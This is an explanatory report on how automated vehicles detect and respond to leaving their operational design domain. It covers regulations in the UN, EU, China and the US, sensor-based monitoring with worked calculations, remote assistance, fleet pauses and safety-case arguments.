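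Under the summer 2026 draft of the UN guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), deployment in a new area may need no change to the domain if the area falls within the existing bounds and the manufacturer has considered the conditions and environment there. If the traffic laws differ from those the system has been shown to obey, or if people drive differently, the manufacturer has to amend the safety case.

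For example, a shuttle might operate in a flat city without trams. Moving it to a neighbouring city with the same kinds of road, weather and traffic would probably require no change. Another city has trams. An earlier draft, from April 2026, allowed the exemption only if there was no new traffic density and no new "dynamic element types", meaning kinds of moving object. Trams would be a new type, so the manufacturer would have to extend the domain and provide evidence for the extension. A third city, across a border, has no trams and matches the first on every attribute, but drivers there routinely edge forward at pedestrian crossings. The domain description could stay the same, but the safety case would have to change.

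WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, proposed the April wording and gave the reason for the third case. GlobalAutoRegs reports that WMG pointed out that an operational design domain does not define traffic behaviour, so a sentence that treated a change of behaviour as a change of domain would have been wrong. The proposal is sensible, but a monitor that compares the road with the written domain will detect nothing wrong in the third city. The only protection is that the manufacturer studied local driving before it arrived.

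European law is stricter when the domain lists locations. Ciuffo and colleagues let the manufacturer decide how finely to describe geography, provided it can justify the choice to the authority. When the manufacturer adds locations, however, the authority must amend the type approval, possibly after further tests. Once the approval covers a location, nobody should need to retest whether the system can drive there. National or local authorities may still set conditions for the transport service as a whole and ask the operator how the vehicle will cope with expected local conditions, but they should not duplicate the approval's requirements.

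### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721:2026, its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In January, China's representative told a UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation with more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which vehicle models may enter the Chinese market.

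Some of the added detail concerns where the car stops. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises the standard, if the driver of a Level 3 system does not take over, the system must be able to change lanes during its minimal risk manoeuvre and must aim to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver may intervene at any time during the manoeuvre. Afterwards, nobody can switch the system on again without restarting the vehicle's drive system. A Level 4 system must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

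The Chinese rule comes close to Smith's standard of what a sound system could reach, since a Level 3 car that left its domain because of rain would have to try to reach the roadside. It is more demanding than the first version of Regulation 157, which provided for a stop within the lane, because it requires lane changes. To pull over from the middle lane, a car needs sensors that work well to the side and behind in the same weather that took it out of its domain.

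### Permits in the United States

No federal agency approves the domain of an American driverless car before it goes on the road. In states that require permits, the manufacturer describes the domain in its application, and the permit restricts the vehicle to that domain. California established this approach in its first rules for public deployment, in 2018. The manufacturer had to identify the domain and name common conditions, such as snow, fog, wet roads and construction zones, in which the vehicle could not operate reliably. It also had to describe what the vehicle would do outside the domain and certify that the vehicle was designed to be incapable of driving itself there. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then decided on the application, and a company that wanted to extend its domain had to apply again.

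The word "incapable" suits boundaries that a computer can check against a map or a clock. A car whose software will not plan a route beyond the city limits cannot drive itself there. A certificate that a car is incapable of driving itself in fog is only as reliable as the car's ability to recognise fog. The rule also requires a description of how the vehicle responds outside its domain, which shows that regulators expected vehicles to end up there occasionally.

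California has since revised its rules. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a test driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the automated system's behaviour, and must be able to take over immediately. A person therefore does much of the domain monitoring during tests with a driver. The revised rules also define an "avoidance area", in line with a state law that requires a manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area that emergency officials identify, such as the streets around a fire. Officials set this boundary at short notice, and the company learns of it by message rather than from the car's sensors.

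The global regulation could eventually change the federal position. NHTSA asked the public in January 2026 whether the draft was technically feasible, whether it conflicted with existing US safety standards and how it might affect innovation. The AAMVA (2026), an association of the officials who run vehicle licensing and registration in North America, replied that it supported the draft's focus on performance rather than prescription.

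### Fixed rules or a safety case

The ten-second rule is prescriptive. It sets a number, so a timed track test can show whether a car complies. The new UN rules are mostly less prescriptive. A co-chair of the group that drafted them told the Forum in March 2026 that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. According to UN News (2026), the safety management system must cover the whole life of the driving system and undergo audits.

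Fixed rules treat every manufacturer alike, and a small authority can enforce them without understanding the software. They also give drivers the same minimum delay before an automatic stop in every car. But they only cover situations that someone foresaw. Regulation 157 needed an amendment before it could cover ordinary motorway speeds, and it still does not cover city streets. The EU's list of conditions includes fog but not ice. A fixed delay can also be wrong for some conditions, since ten seconds of continued driving may be harmless on a road with faded markings but dangerous in dense fog.

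A safety case lets the same regulation cover a shuttle on a campus and a lorry on a desert highway. The manufacturer has to find the hazards of its own domain, including those that no legislator listed, and show how the vehicle deals with them. Gardner sees this as a move towards flexible rules based on outcomes, and expects a single framework to shorten the route to market. The drawback is that the manufacturer now defines the domain, argues that it is safe and produces most of the evidence. A weak argument may be hard to spot, because the people best able to criticise it work for the company. How much such an argument can establish about missed exits is a separate question.

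Much therefore depends on the authority that assesses the safety case. In January 2026, Switzerland asked the working party whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that they would apply only to authorities that grant approvals. Under mutual recognition, a country may then have to admit a car based on another country's assessment, without the staff to check it. This matters much more for a safety case than for a rule that can be checked with a stopwatch, because anyone can repeat a timed test. The guidance document is the main tool for getting authorities to interpret safety cases consistently. The international motoring federation, the FIA, welcomes the rules in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but calls them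 the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

In practice regulators combine the two approaches. The EU asks for a safety case and also lists conditions that every vehicle must recognise. China builds on the UN draft and specifies where the car should stop. Fixed rules seem best suited to what happens after the car recognises an exit, because warning times, braking and stopping places are easy to measure. Recognition is harder to regulate this way because the relevant conditions differ between domains, but a regulator could still require a car whose domain excludes fog to detect fog of a stated density within a stated time, and test it in a fog chamber. Neither Regulation 157 nor the EU regulation sets such a figure, or a maximum share of exits that a car may miss.

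## How a vehicle checks that it is inside its domain

Each manufacturer decides how its own domain monitor works, since there is no required detection rate. Once the car has a value for every attribute, comparing those values with the domain description is simple. Obtaining the values is harder, and Shakeri notes that the techniques for measuring them remain largely unstandardised.

### From a reading to a decision

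The invented motorway car may drive itself only in rain below 2.5 mm/h. To check that one attribute, its monitor could repeat five steps several times a second:

1. Gather evidence, such as the reading of a rain sensor, a weather radar image and any loss of range in the lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.
2. Combine the evidence into an estimate with a margin of error, for example 1.9 mm/h with a typical error of 0.2.
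3. Compare the estimate with the limit.
4. Estimate whether the rain will stay below the limit for the next few seconds and along the next stretch of road.
5. Continue, restrict the driving (for instance to 80 km/h) or issue a transition demand.

The monitor does the same for every attribute.

If the estimated rain rate is 2.4 mm/h and the typical error is 0.2 mm/h, the actual rate may well be over the limit. A conference paper, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring with Uncertain Measurements* (2024), handles vague driving conditions with fuzzy sets, in which a value can belong to a category to some degree. Rain at 2.4 mm/h might count as 0.6 "light" and 0.4 "moderate", and a small error in the reading then changes the result only a little. These degrees describe how well a word fits the rain, unlike probabilities, which would describe how likely the rain is to exceed a given rate.

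A method based on probabilities can also look ahead. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, describe a monitor that covers the road environment, the system's own behaviour and the state of the vehicle, including its tyre pressure. In a simple version, it makes two assumptions about each variable:

- reading = actual value + measurement error
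- actual value = actual value one step earlier + a random change

Suppose the car estimates the rain at 1.9 mm/h. The errors of this estimate and of any single reading each have a standard deviation of 0.2 mm/h, and the random change per step has a standard deviation of 0.1 mm/h. The prediction in the paper's example covers ten half-second steps. The variances add, so a reading five seconds from now has a variance of 0.2² + 10 × 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.18 and a standard deviation of about 0.42 mm/h. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the reading has an 8% chance of exceeding 2.5 mm/h. If the estimate were 2.2 mm/h, the chance would be 24%.

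Ríos Insua and colleagues set two thresholds on this probability, one for an ordinary warning and a higher one for a critical warning. With thresholds of 5% and 20%, the driver would get an ordinary warning at 1.9 mm/h and a critical one at 2.2 mm/h, though both estimates still put the car inside its domain. Lowering the thresholds gives earlier warnings but more false exits.

This simple model predicts sudden changes poorly. It centres the forecast on the present value, so on a dry road it always forecasts a dry road and cannot anticipate the edge of a shower. The method also raises an alert when a reading was very unlikely under the forecast, but by then the car is already in the rain. Ríos Insua and colleagues examined the method only in simulation.

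Checking the written attributes may also miss problems in the system's learned parts, such as a neural network that finds lane lines in camera images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, points out that engineers often use learning because nobody can write a full specification of the task. The written domain therefore need not match the range of data on which the network trained. A low sun on a wet motorway may satisfy every row of the motorway table and still produce images unlike any in the training data (out-of-distribution inputs).

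Some designs add a second check for this reason. The *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), an architecture for supervising automated vehicles, combines monitors of the driving functions with anomaly monitors. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun's research project at the University of Waterloo, describes an in-car monitor that uses the results of earlier testing, so its warnings depend partly on how likely the system was to fail in known test conditions.

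### Where the evidence comes from

No single source covers all the attributes in the motorway table. The sources also differ in how far ahead of the car they reach, which matters as much as their accuracy.

| Source | Can supply | Cannot supply | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map and positioning | Road type, number and width of lanes, tunnels, region | Weather, traffic, road works newer than the map | The whole route |
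| Cameras, lidar and radar | Lane markings, other road users, cones, some measure of rain and fog | Thin ice or the depth of a puddle, in most cases | A few hundred metres at best |
| Rain sensor, wipers, thermometer | Water on the windscreen, air temperature | Rain further on, temperature of the road surface | None |
| Checks of the system's own sensors | Dirt, lost range, failed parts | Conditions the sensors never measure | None |
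| Road operators | Road works, closures, crashes, surface conditions at equipped sites | Stretches without sensors or staff | Many kilometres |
| Weather services | Rain, snow, wind and storms over an area | Conditions in one particular street | Hours |

Wipers and thermometers are cheap, and nearly every car has them, but they measure something slightly different from the attributes in the domain description. Wiper speed depends on how much water reaches the glass, which includes spray from lorries and increases with the car's speed. A bridge can be icy when the air temperature is 3 °C. These readings are therefore useful mainly for prompting the vehicle to check a better source.

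Cameras and lidar can measure weather as well as objects. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, cite earlier methods that estimate rainfall from lidar data and detect fog in camera images. (SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards that arise although nothing in the car has broken.) Their own monitor uses the loss of lidar range in rain to set a speed limit. It treats the vehicle ahead as stationary and calculates the distance the car needs in order to stop:

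stopping distance = (v + ρa)² / (2μg) + vρ + ½aρ²

Here v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a the highest acceleration it might apply during that time, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The speed limit is the speed at which the stopping distance equals the lidar's detection range. On a wet road with μ = 0.45, ρ = 0.5 s and a = 2 m/s², a range of 100 m allows 96 km/h, and a range of 60 m allows 72 km/h. The monitor then takes the lower of this speed and a rough estimate of the speed at which the tyres would aquaplane.

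This meets Khastgir's objection that ordinary visibility figures describe human eyesight, because the limit depends on what the car's own sensor can detect. It also gives the car an option short of stopping. But the method estimates friction from the depth of water on the road, which it derives from rainfall and the length and slope of the drainage path, so a blocked drain would make the estimate too high. Yu and colleagues demonstrated the monitor in simulation. The monitor's road module fits flat planes to lidar measurements of the surface and looks for points that lie off the plane, which works for an open pothole but probably not for one full of water.

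Road operators have information that a car cannot gather itself. CEDR (2022), the association of European road authorities, groups attributes by how they change: the fixed layout, the road surface, traffic and its management, digital services, and weather and visibility. Each group needs updates at a different rate. CEDR also claims that off-board sensing can measure any attribute in a domain description. This may be true in principle, but road authorities have weather stations only at selected sites, which can miss a patch of fog on the motorway between them.

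The terms used to report conditions may also differ from those that define the vehicle's domain. A list from Traficom (2023), the Finnish transport agency, includes road friction, cold pavement that may turn icy if wet, work zones, crash scenes and debris. It grades flooding as "light to moderate", meaning puddles, or heavy enough to stop low vehicles. The motorway car's table forbids all standing water, so either grade puts the car outside its domain. A message such as "moderate rain" is harder to use because the term has no agreed rainfall rate. CEDR's *Traffic Management for Connected and Automated Driving* tried to identify the information that carmakers, traffic managers and maintenance crews need most in traffic jams, bad weather and road works, and checked its priorities with a survey and workshops.

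A server outside the car can also do much of the comparison. In the NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026), a format for map data in vehicles, a server marks roads or individual lanes as ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for a given type of driving system. The decision can draw on infrastructure data, reports from other vehicles and human supervision, and can vary with the time of day. The system must not switch on if a road is PROHIBITED. If the road is ALLOWED, the car still checks with its own sensors before the system switches on.

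Under this rule, a wrong PROHIBITED from the server inconveniences the driver, while a wrong ALLOWED is dangerous if the car's sensors also cannot recognise the problem. The NDS Association presents the short verdict as an advantage because the car receives less data and needs less logic. However, the car cannot tell whether a road is ALLOWED because someone has confirmed that it is dry or because nobody has reported rain.

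Finally, the car has to check the sensors that all this depends on. In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) distinguish checks of single components, which return "working" or "not working", from functional monitoring, which determines how each part's state affects the driving as a whole. A lidar covered in road salt may pass a test of its electronics even though its range has halved. The paper also mentions Koopman's proposal that the vehicle occasionally perform manoeuvres to test its remaining abilities. For instance, braking lightly on an empty road might give some idea of the grip.

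### How far ahead the car has to look

Regulation 157's 524 m of warning for a known exit at 130 km/h is one result of a general formula:

warning distance = v × t + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed, t the time allowed for the driver's response and b the braking rate. With Regulation 157's ten seconds and 4 m/s², this gives:

| Speed | Ten seconds of driving | Braking to a stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
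| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m |
| 110 km/h | 306 m | 117 m | 422 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

Makers of long-range automotive radar and lidar commonly advertise ranges of 200 to 300 m. A car that relied on sensors with a range of 250 m could give the full warning and still stop before the boundary only at speeds up to 72 km/h. At 130 km/h, it would be less than seven seconds from the boundary when it first detected it, and would have to brake to a stop within that distance.

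Even these figures understate the difficulty. The 250 m range is for detecting an object, such as a car or a large piece of debris. Measuring rainfall or friction at that distance is much harder, and a rain sensor on the windscreen cannot measure rain further ahead. The rain may also be moving towards the car. If a shower approaches at 10 m/s, it covers another 190 m during the ten seconds the driver has to respond and the nine seconds the car then takes to brake. To stop before meeting it, the car would have to detect it about 714 m away.

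Regulation 157 accepts a late transition demand for such unplanned events. A manufacturer that wants to give earlier warning needs evidence from beyond the sensors' range. The patent application *Method and System for Estimation of an Operational Design Domain Boundary* (European Patent Office, 2023) combines two kinds of evidence. The car first uses fixed features along the route, such as a tunnel 8 km away, to estimate where it will have to stop driving itself. It then checks data from vehicles further along the route against its own domain conditions. If a vehicle 3 km ahead is in heavy rain, the car expects to leave its domain at the rain instead of the tunnel.

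Checking the other vehicle's data against the first car's conditions is sensible because two cars may have different limits. The method works only if a vehicle ahead shares its data, which is more likely in busy daytime traffic than late at night. The patent application includes no evidence of how often the method would predict an exit.

Remote evidence can also be out of date. By the time a radar image is five minutes old, a car travelling at 130 km/h has driven almost 11 km. The monitor has to estimate how far the shower has moved in those five minutes before comparing it with the route, and any error in the shower's estimated speed causes a larger position error as the image gets older. Ríos Insua and colleagues' forecast uses fresh readings but looks only five seconds ahead, about 180 m at that speed, though they allow the horizon to vary and ask that it cover at least the driver's reaction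 time plus a margin.

### When a reading hovers at the limit

Suppose the motorway car's one-minute rain averages are 2.3, 2.6, 2.4, 2.7, 2.4, 2.6, 2.2 and 1.9 mm/h. With a single limit of 2.5 mm/h, the car leaves its domain three times in eight minutes. Each time, it would ask the driver to take over, then offer to drive again a minute later. This rapid switching, called flicker, is tiresome and causes risky handovers when the rain has changed by only a few tenths of a millimetre per hour.

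Engineers usually deal with this by setting separate limits for leaving and returning, as a thermostat does to keep a boiler from switching on and off continually. The car leaves its domain when the rain reaches 2.5 mm/h, but its system becomes available again only when the rain falls below 2.0 mm/h. With the same eight readings, the car leaves its domain once, at the second reading, and the system becomes available again at the last. However, the driver has to drive for three minutes (at 2.4, 2.4 and 2.2 mm/h) when the written domain would have allowed the system to drive.

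The gap has to lie on the safe side of the written limit. Letting the car carry on until 3.0 mm/h would also stop the flicker, but the car would then drive in conditions its makers never approved, and the system would miss exits by design. The size of the gap depends on the measurement error. If two readings of the same rain typically differ by 0.3 mm/h, a gap of 0.1 mm/h would do very little to stop the flicker.

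A manufacturer can also require a condition to last for a set time before the system reacts, as SAE International and ISO allow for short lapses. After an exit, a long delay before returning has little downside except that the system is available less of the time. For example, a car could exit as soon as it detects ice and wait until ten minutes after the last sign of ice before making automated driving available again.

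Separate entry and exit limits differ from the two warning thresholds that Ríos Insua and colleagues use, which determine how urgent a warning is. A probability that wavers around 20% could make the critical warning flicker too, so a designer who wanted steady warnings would need a gap between the probabilities that turn it on and off.

### When the car itself loses capability

A car's safe limits can also narrow when the car itself is damaged. A stone that cracks the lidar's window can put the car outside those limits even on a dry, empty road. *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell's thesis from the University of Waterloo, proposes keeping a copy of the domain description in the running system and tightening it when the car loses capability. The result is a restricted operational domain, a subset of the original.

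Nolte and colleagues describe a system in which health monitors check the sensors, computers and brakes, and a manager uses the results to determine which restrictions apply. A separate monitor checks whether the car is operating within those restrictions, and a supervisor selects the driving mode, up to an emergency manoeuvre.

Suppose the motorway car is travelling at 110 km/h on a dry road when its lidar's range drops to 60 m. With a friction coefficient of 0.7 and the same response time as before, the formula from Yu and colleagues gives a highest safe speed of 88 km/h. The manager writes this limit into the restricted domain, which puts the car outside it, even though nothing on the road has changed and every row of the original table still holds. The supervisor then slows the car to 88 km/h, which brings it back inside. If it starts to rain, the same 60 m allows only 72 km/h, which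 is below the table's ordinary wet-weather limit of 80 km/h.

Without the restricted domain, the designer could only ignore the damage or stop the car for any fault, and both are poor options. Mut, Sauter and colleagues use weakened brakes to make the same case in *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, a short proposal from the German Aerospace Center. The car could lower its top speed or keep larger gaps, and it would stop only if no suitable set of limits existed. For example, if the brakes can slow the car at only 5 m/s² instead of the usual 8, it must drop from 110 to 87 km/h to keep the same braking distance.

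Mut and colleagues argue that driving on can be safer than stopping somewhere unknown or dangerous, such as on an emergency lane. This is plausible for a short drive to the next exit, but only if the car knows how much braking ability it has lost, and a fault that weakens the brakes may also disturb the measurement of them. Driving slowly is also risky. If the remaining capability allows only 40 km/h on a motorway, there may be no safe speed within the restricted domain, and the car ought to leave the road or stop.

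Every restricted domain also needs evidence that the car drives safely within it. Six components that each either work or fail give 64 combinations, before counting partial failures. Koopman's proposal to divide a domain into many small ones, summarised in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026), has a similar drawback. The car drives differently in each small domain, for example slowly and carefully on ice. This makes its behaviour easier to specify, but the car then has to recognise which small domain it is in.

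Researchers disagree about where to put the monitoring logic. Many designs put it in a separate layer, which can switch the car from normal to degraded driving but cannot influence individual decisions. Nolte and colleagues object that this makes it difficult to respond to a fault tactically, for example by not overtaking when the view to the rear is poor. They want the planning software to receive the restrictions directly, but they accept that critical errors may need a redundant fallback layer because tactical decisions can take seconds. Colwell's thesis leaves out much of this connection to the driving software, which Nolte and colleagues list as future work for the design.

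The choice of degraded modes also affects what a manufacturer has to build, because a car that must keep driving after losing a sensor needs more spare equipment than one that only has to stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) assigns each possible fault one of three policies: normal driving, degraded driving, or only the manoeuvre that stops the car.

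Ferreira and Fallahi's design calculation gives each sensor a score between 0 and 1 for each task. It combines overlapping sensors the way Christensen and colleagues combine recorded points, so each extra sensor adds less than the last. If a camera scores 0.6, a radar 0.5 and a lidar 0.7, their combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.94. Without the lidar it is 0.80, or 85% of the original. A designer who requires 90% for normal driving and 70% for degraded driving would then allow only degraded driving. Ferreira and Fallahi stress that the score is not a probability, and rain that blinds the camera and lidar together would need separate treatment. A second test covers each direction around the car, since a car can have plenty of sensing overall and still be blind on its left side. They tried the calculation on an invented vehicle, so the numbers don't describe real vehicles.

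### Checks by people outside the car

A driverless car that reaches something it cannot handle can request help from a person at a remote centre. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice, for example by confirming that a lane is closed or marking a path around an obstacle, and the automated system continues to drive. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a wireless link.

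Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses remote assistance agents. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company says these agents do not directly steer or control the cars, and that only an event response team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. With one agent for roughly 43 cars, the agents cannot watch every car continuously, so a car usually has to request help before anyone looks at it.

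Remote assistance depends on the domain monitor. If the monitor classifies a flooded street as outside the domain, an agent can look at the car's camera images and suggest another route, but if it misses the flood, the car may not call for help. An agent can also make matters worse by approving a route that the car had rightly flagged. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American operators how they use remote staff, and all claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office thinks a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. It also found that companies set their own limits on connection delay. At 50 km/h, a half-second delay puts the car 7 m beyond the position the agent sees.

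Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue for remote driving in many situations. A remote assistant can help only once the car has stopped, perhaps in traffic, whereas a remote driver can take over while the car is moving and drive it through several miles of road works. Hans works for Vay, which sells remote driving, and the comparison relies on an example of motorway lorries, without measurements. Hans and Walter acknowledge that the main weakness of remote driving is its need for a fast and stable connection, which mobile networks provide only on isolated stretches of road.

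Brettin and colleagues see a more serious problem when a car reaches road works outside its domain and a remote driver takes over. If the connection then fails, the remote driver cannot control the car, and the automated system is in conditions it was not designed for. Braking in a straight line is not a reliable solution. An earlier simulation by members of the same group found that it could be unsafe on an urban road with another vehicle following. A British guideline for remotely operated vehicles requires an on-board ability to stop safely when the link fails.

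They propose allowing remote driving only where the car can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a system built only for that purpose. Such a system might be able to steer to the roadside within road works even if it could not drive through them. This departs from ISO 23793-1, the international standard on these manoeuvres, which treats them as a function of the automated driving system. A system with a single task is easier to build, but someone still has to describe its limits and check that the car is inside them.

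An intermediate arrangement, described in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), lets a person at a control centre request limited autonomous driving, full autonomous driving, remote manual driving or an emergency stop, while an on-board monitor checks for violations of the safety requirements. Only a person can release the emergency brake. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues assessed a related method for passing responsibility between the system and people, using parcel delivery vehicles in the laboratory and on a test field.

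### Stopping the fleet before the weather changes

A fleet operator can also act before any car reaches the limit of its domain. It can stop offering rides when a storm is forecast, close a district on the map, or send cars back to the depot. The server in the NDS Association's scheme could deliver such a closure by marking the roads as PROHIBITED, and the scheme's description mentions bad weather as a reason. California's avoidance areas work similarly, except that emergency officials choose the streets.

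The timing calculation is similar to the look-ahead sum, but in hours instead of seconds. Suppose a forecast puts a storm over a city at 18:00, give or take 30 minutes. The longest ride takes 40 minutes and the drive back to the depot another 20. The operator must stop accepting rides at 16:30 to have every car off the road before the earliest likely arrival. If the storm comes at 18:30, the fleet has been idle for longer than necessary, and if it passes to the north, the operator has lost an evening's income unnecessarily. An operator that waits for a more certain forecast has less time to clear the roads, and some cars may still be carrying passengers when the rain starts.

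A fleet-wide pause helps protect against a weak monitor because it does not require each car to recognise standing water. But forecasts cover whole districts, so the operator has to decide how much of the city to close when water may collect only under a particular railway bridge. A person or program must also have the authority to order the pause and a rule for when to do so, such as when forecast rainfall exceeds the fleet's limit. Weather that develops within a few minutes leaves too little time to order a pause, and a rain forecast cannot predict a burst water main, which can also flood a street.

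## What a safety argument about domain exit can prove

The EU regulation and the new UN rules require a safety case, so manufacturers have to argue in writing that leaving the domain is acceptably safe. Such an argument splits a broad claim into narrower ones until a test, an analysis or road data can support each one.

### An argument for automated trucks

In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) work through a small example for automated trucks that drive between logistics centres. The excerpt they give from the trucks' domain includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The argument's main claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves this domain. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is the car industry's usual definition of safety, and a system can meet it and still have some accidents.

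Three narrower claims support the main one:

1. The truck correctly determines the value of each attribute, here the road type and the snowfall.
2. From these values, it correctly concludes that it has left its domain.
3. It then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The example marks where evidence belongs but supplies none, because its purpose is to show how an argument should grow during development. A manufacturer might fill the gaps like this:

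| Claim | Suitable evidence | Too weak on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Road type is correct | Comparison with surveyed roads, including diversions and new junctions | Drives on roads that have not changed since mapping |
| Snowfall is correct | Recordings in natural snow beside a reference instrument, many of them near the limit | Recordings in light snow |
| Exit is recognised from the values | Software checks at every limit in the description | A few sample drives |
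| Stop is carried out | Track tests and simulations of stops in snow and traffic | Stops on a dry, empty track |

The claim that the system recognises an exit from the measured values is the easiest to support, because the comparison is a short program that engineers can check thoroughly. A claim about detecting snowfall is much harder to support. If a truck detects 95% of heavy snowfalls, correctly recognises the exit in 99.9% of those cases and completes 98% of the stops it begins, it responds properly to about 93% of exits into heavy snow. Most of the failures come from sensing the snow, so improving the comparison software would hardly help.

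Loba and colleagues start from a general template that has no claim about carrying out the stop. They add one for the trucks and conclude that the template itself needs correcting. A truck that recognised every exit but kept driving would have satisfied both of the original template's narrower claims.

They also warn against writing the argument at the end of development, because engineers then tend to build it around the evidence they already have. A truck developer, for example, usually has many recordings from ordinary driving but few from the edge of the domain.

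After deployment, the manufacturer uses safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds. For the trucks, Loba and colleagues suggest the share of heavy snowfalls that the system misses and the share of minimal risk manoeuvres that reach a minimal risk condition. If the trucks miss too much snow, the manufacturer can change the sensors, narrow the domain, or decide that the indicator's threshold was wrong.

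Both indicators have weaknesses. A truck cannot count the snowfalls it misses, so someone has to compare its records with an independent source, such as weather stations. A truck could also get a perfect snowfall score by pulling over whenever any snow fell. The success rate of stops depends on what counts as a minimal risk condition. If any stop the truck can manage counts, as in Bryant Walker Smith's objection, the rate will be close to 100%. Stopping is also not always the safest way to fail, according to the *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023).

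Developers who followed the University of York's guidance for autonomous systems of all kinds would catch that last problem. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask developers to examine four situations at the boundary: approaching it from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. For each, developers consider whether the system could detect the situation too early or too late, detect it when it isn't happening, miss it when it is, or keep its judgment for too long or too short a time.

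The York guidance also requires an analysis of what lies outside the operational design domain. In one of its examples, a storm blows a drone out to sea, where landing, its usual response, may be wrong. The safety argument for the trucks would similarly need to cover what happens when a truck stops in heavy snow, including whether following drivers can see it.

### What a monitor can test

Shakeri gives the condition that a monitor checks:

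current conditions are inside the domain ⇔ Spec(current conditions) = true

Spec is the written description, which is true only if all its statements are. The monitor has only measured values, however. If x stands for the actual conditions and m for the measured ones, there are two possible errors:

- missed exit: Spec(x) is false but Spec(m) is true
- false exit: Spec(x) is true but Spec(m) is false

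Better sensors bring m closer to x and so reduce both errors.

Even perfect sensors cannot make up for an attribute that the description omits. If the statements mention only attributes A₁ to Aₖ, two situations with the same values for all of these make the same statements true, so Spec gives the same answer for both. For example, a monitor whose description omits smoke cannot distinguish a motorway in clear air from the same motorway under smoke from a burning field. Fitting a smoke detector would not change the result unless someone also added smoke to the description.

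A restrictive description helps somewhat because it requires the monitor to test for smoke if the underlying tree includes it. The monitor still cannot detect conditions that are missing from the tree.

In aviation, too, a written domain can omit a parameter that matters. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "novelty" for data that fall inside the written domain only because of such an omission. In its example, the domain of a learned take-off function is defined by altitude and Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound. The speed of sound depends on air temperature, which the description omits. At 14,000 ft and Mach 0.3, the function may therefore respond as if the aircraft were at Mach 0.225, even though both parameters are within their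 limits.

Kaakai and colleagues argue that a monitor may be unable to detect a condition missing from the domain description, because engineers who could detect it would have included it. This goes slightly too far, since an aircraft can carry a thermometer whose reading nobody thought relevant. The argument is still a good reason to work on finding the right parameters during development. A system can sometimes detect the effects of a missing condition instead, for instance when the function's output leaves its plausible range.

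### Two boundaries that do not match

As the example of low sun on a wet motorway showed, a network's training data create a second boundary, which may not match the written one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a car built for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but appears in so few training images that the network may not have learned it.

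The opposite mismatch can also occur, when a developer trains a motorway system on images of city streets as well to make it more robust. City streets then resemble the network's training data even though they are outside the operational design domain. The table shows which check should raise an alarm in each case.

| | Resembles the training data | Does not resemble the training data |
|---|---|---|
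| **Inside the written domain** | Ordinary motorway: no alarm | Rare European sign: out-of-distribution check only |
| **Outside the written domain** | City street included in the training images: domain monitor only | Chinese sign: domain monitor if the description covers it, and out-of-distribution check |

In an example from aviation, Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft. Because there is too little data on take-offs below sea level, they restrict the learned model to altitudes of 0 ft and above, and the surrounding system has to send lower take-offs to another function. Kaakai and colleagues also allow a model to have a larger domain than the system it serves, as a reserve.

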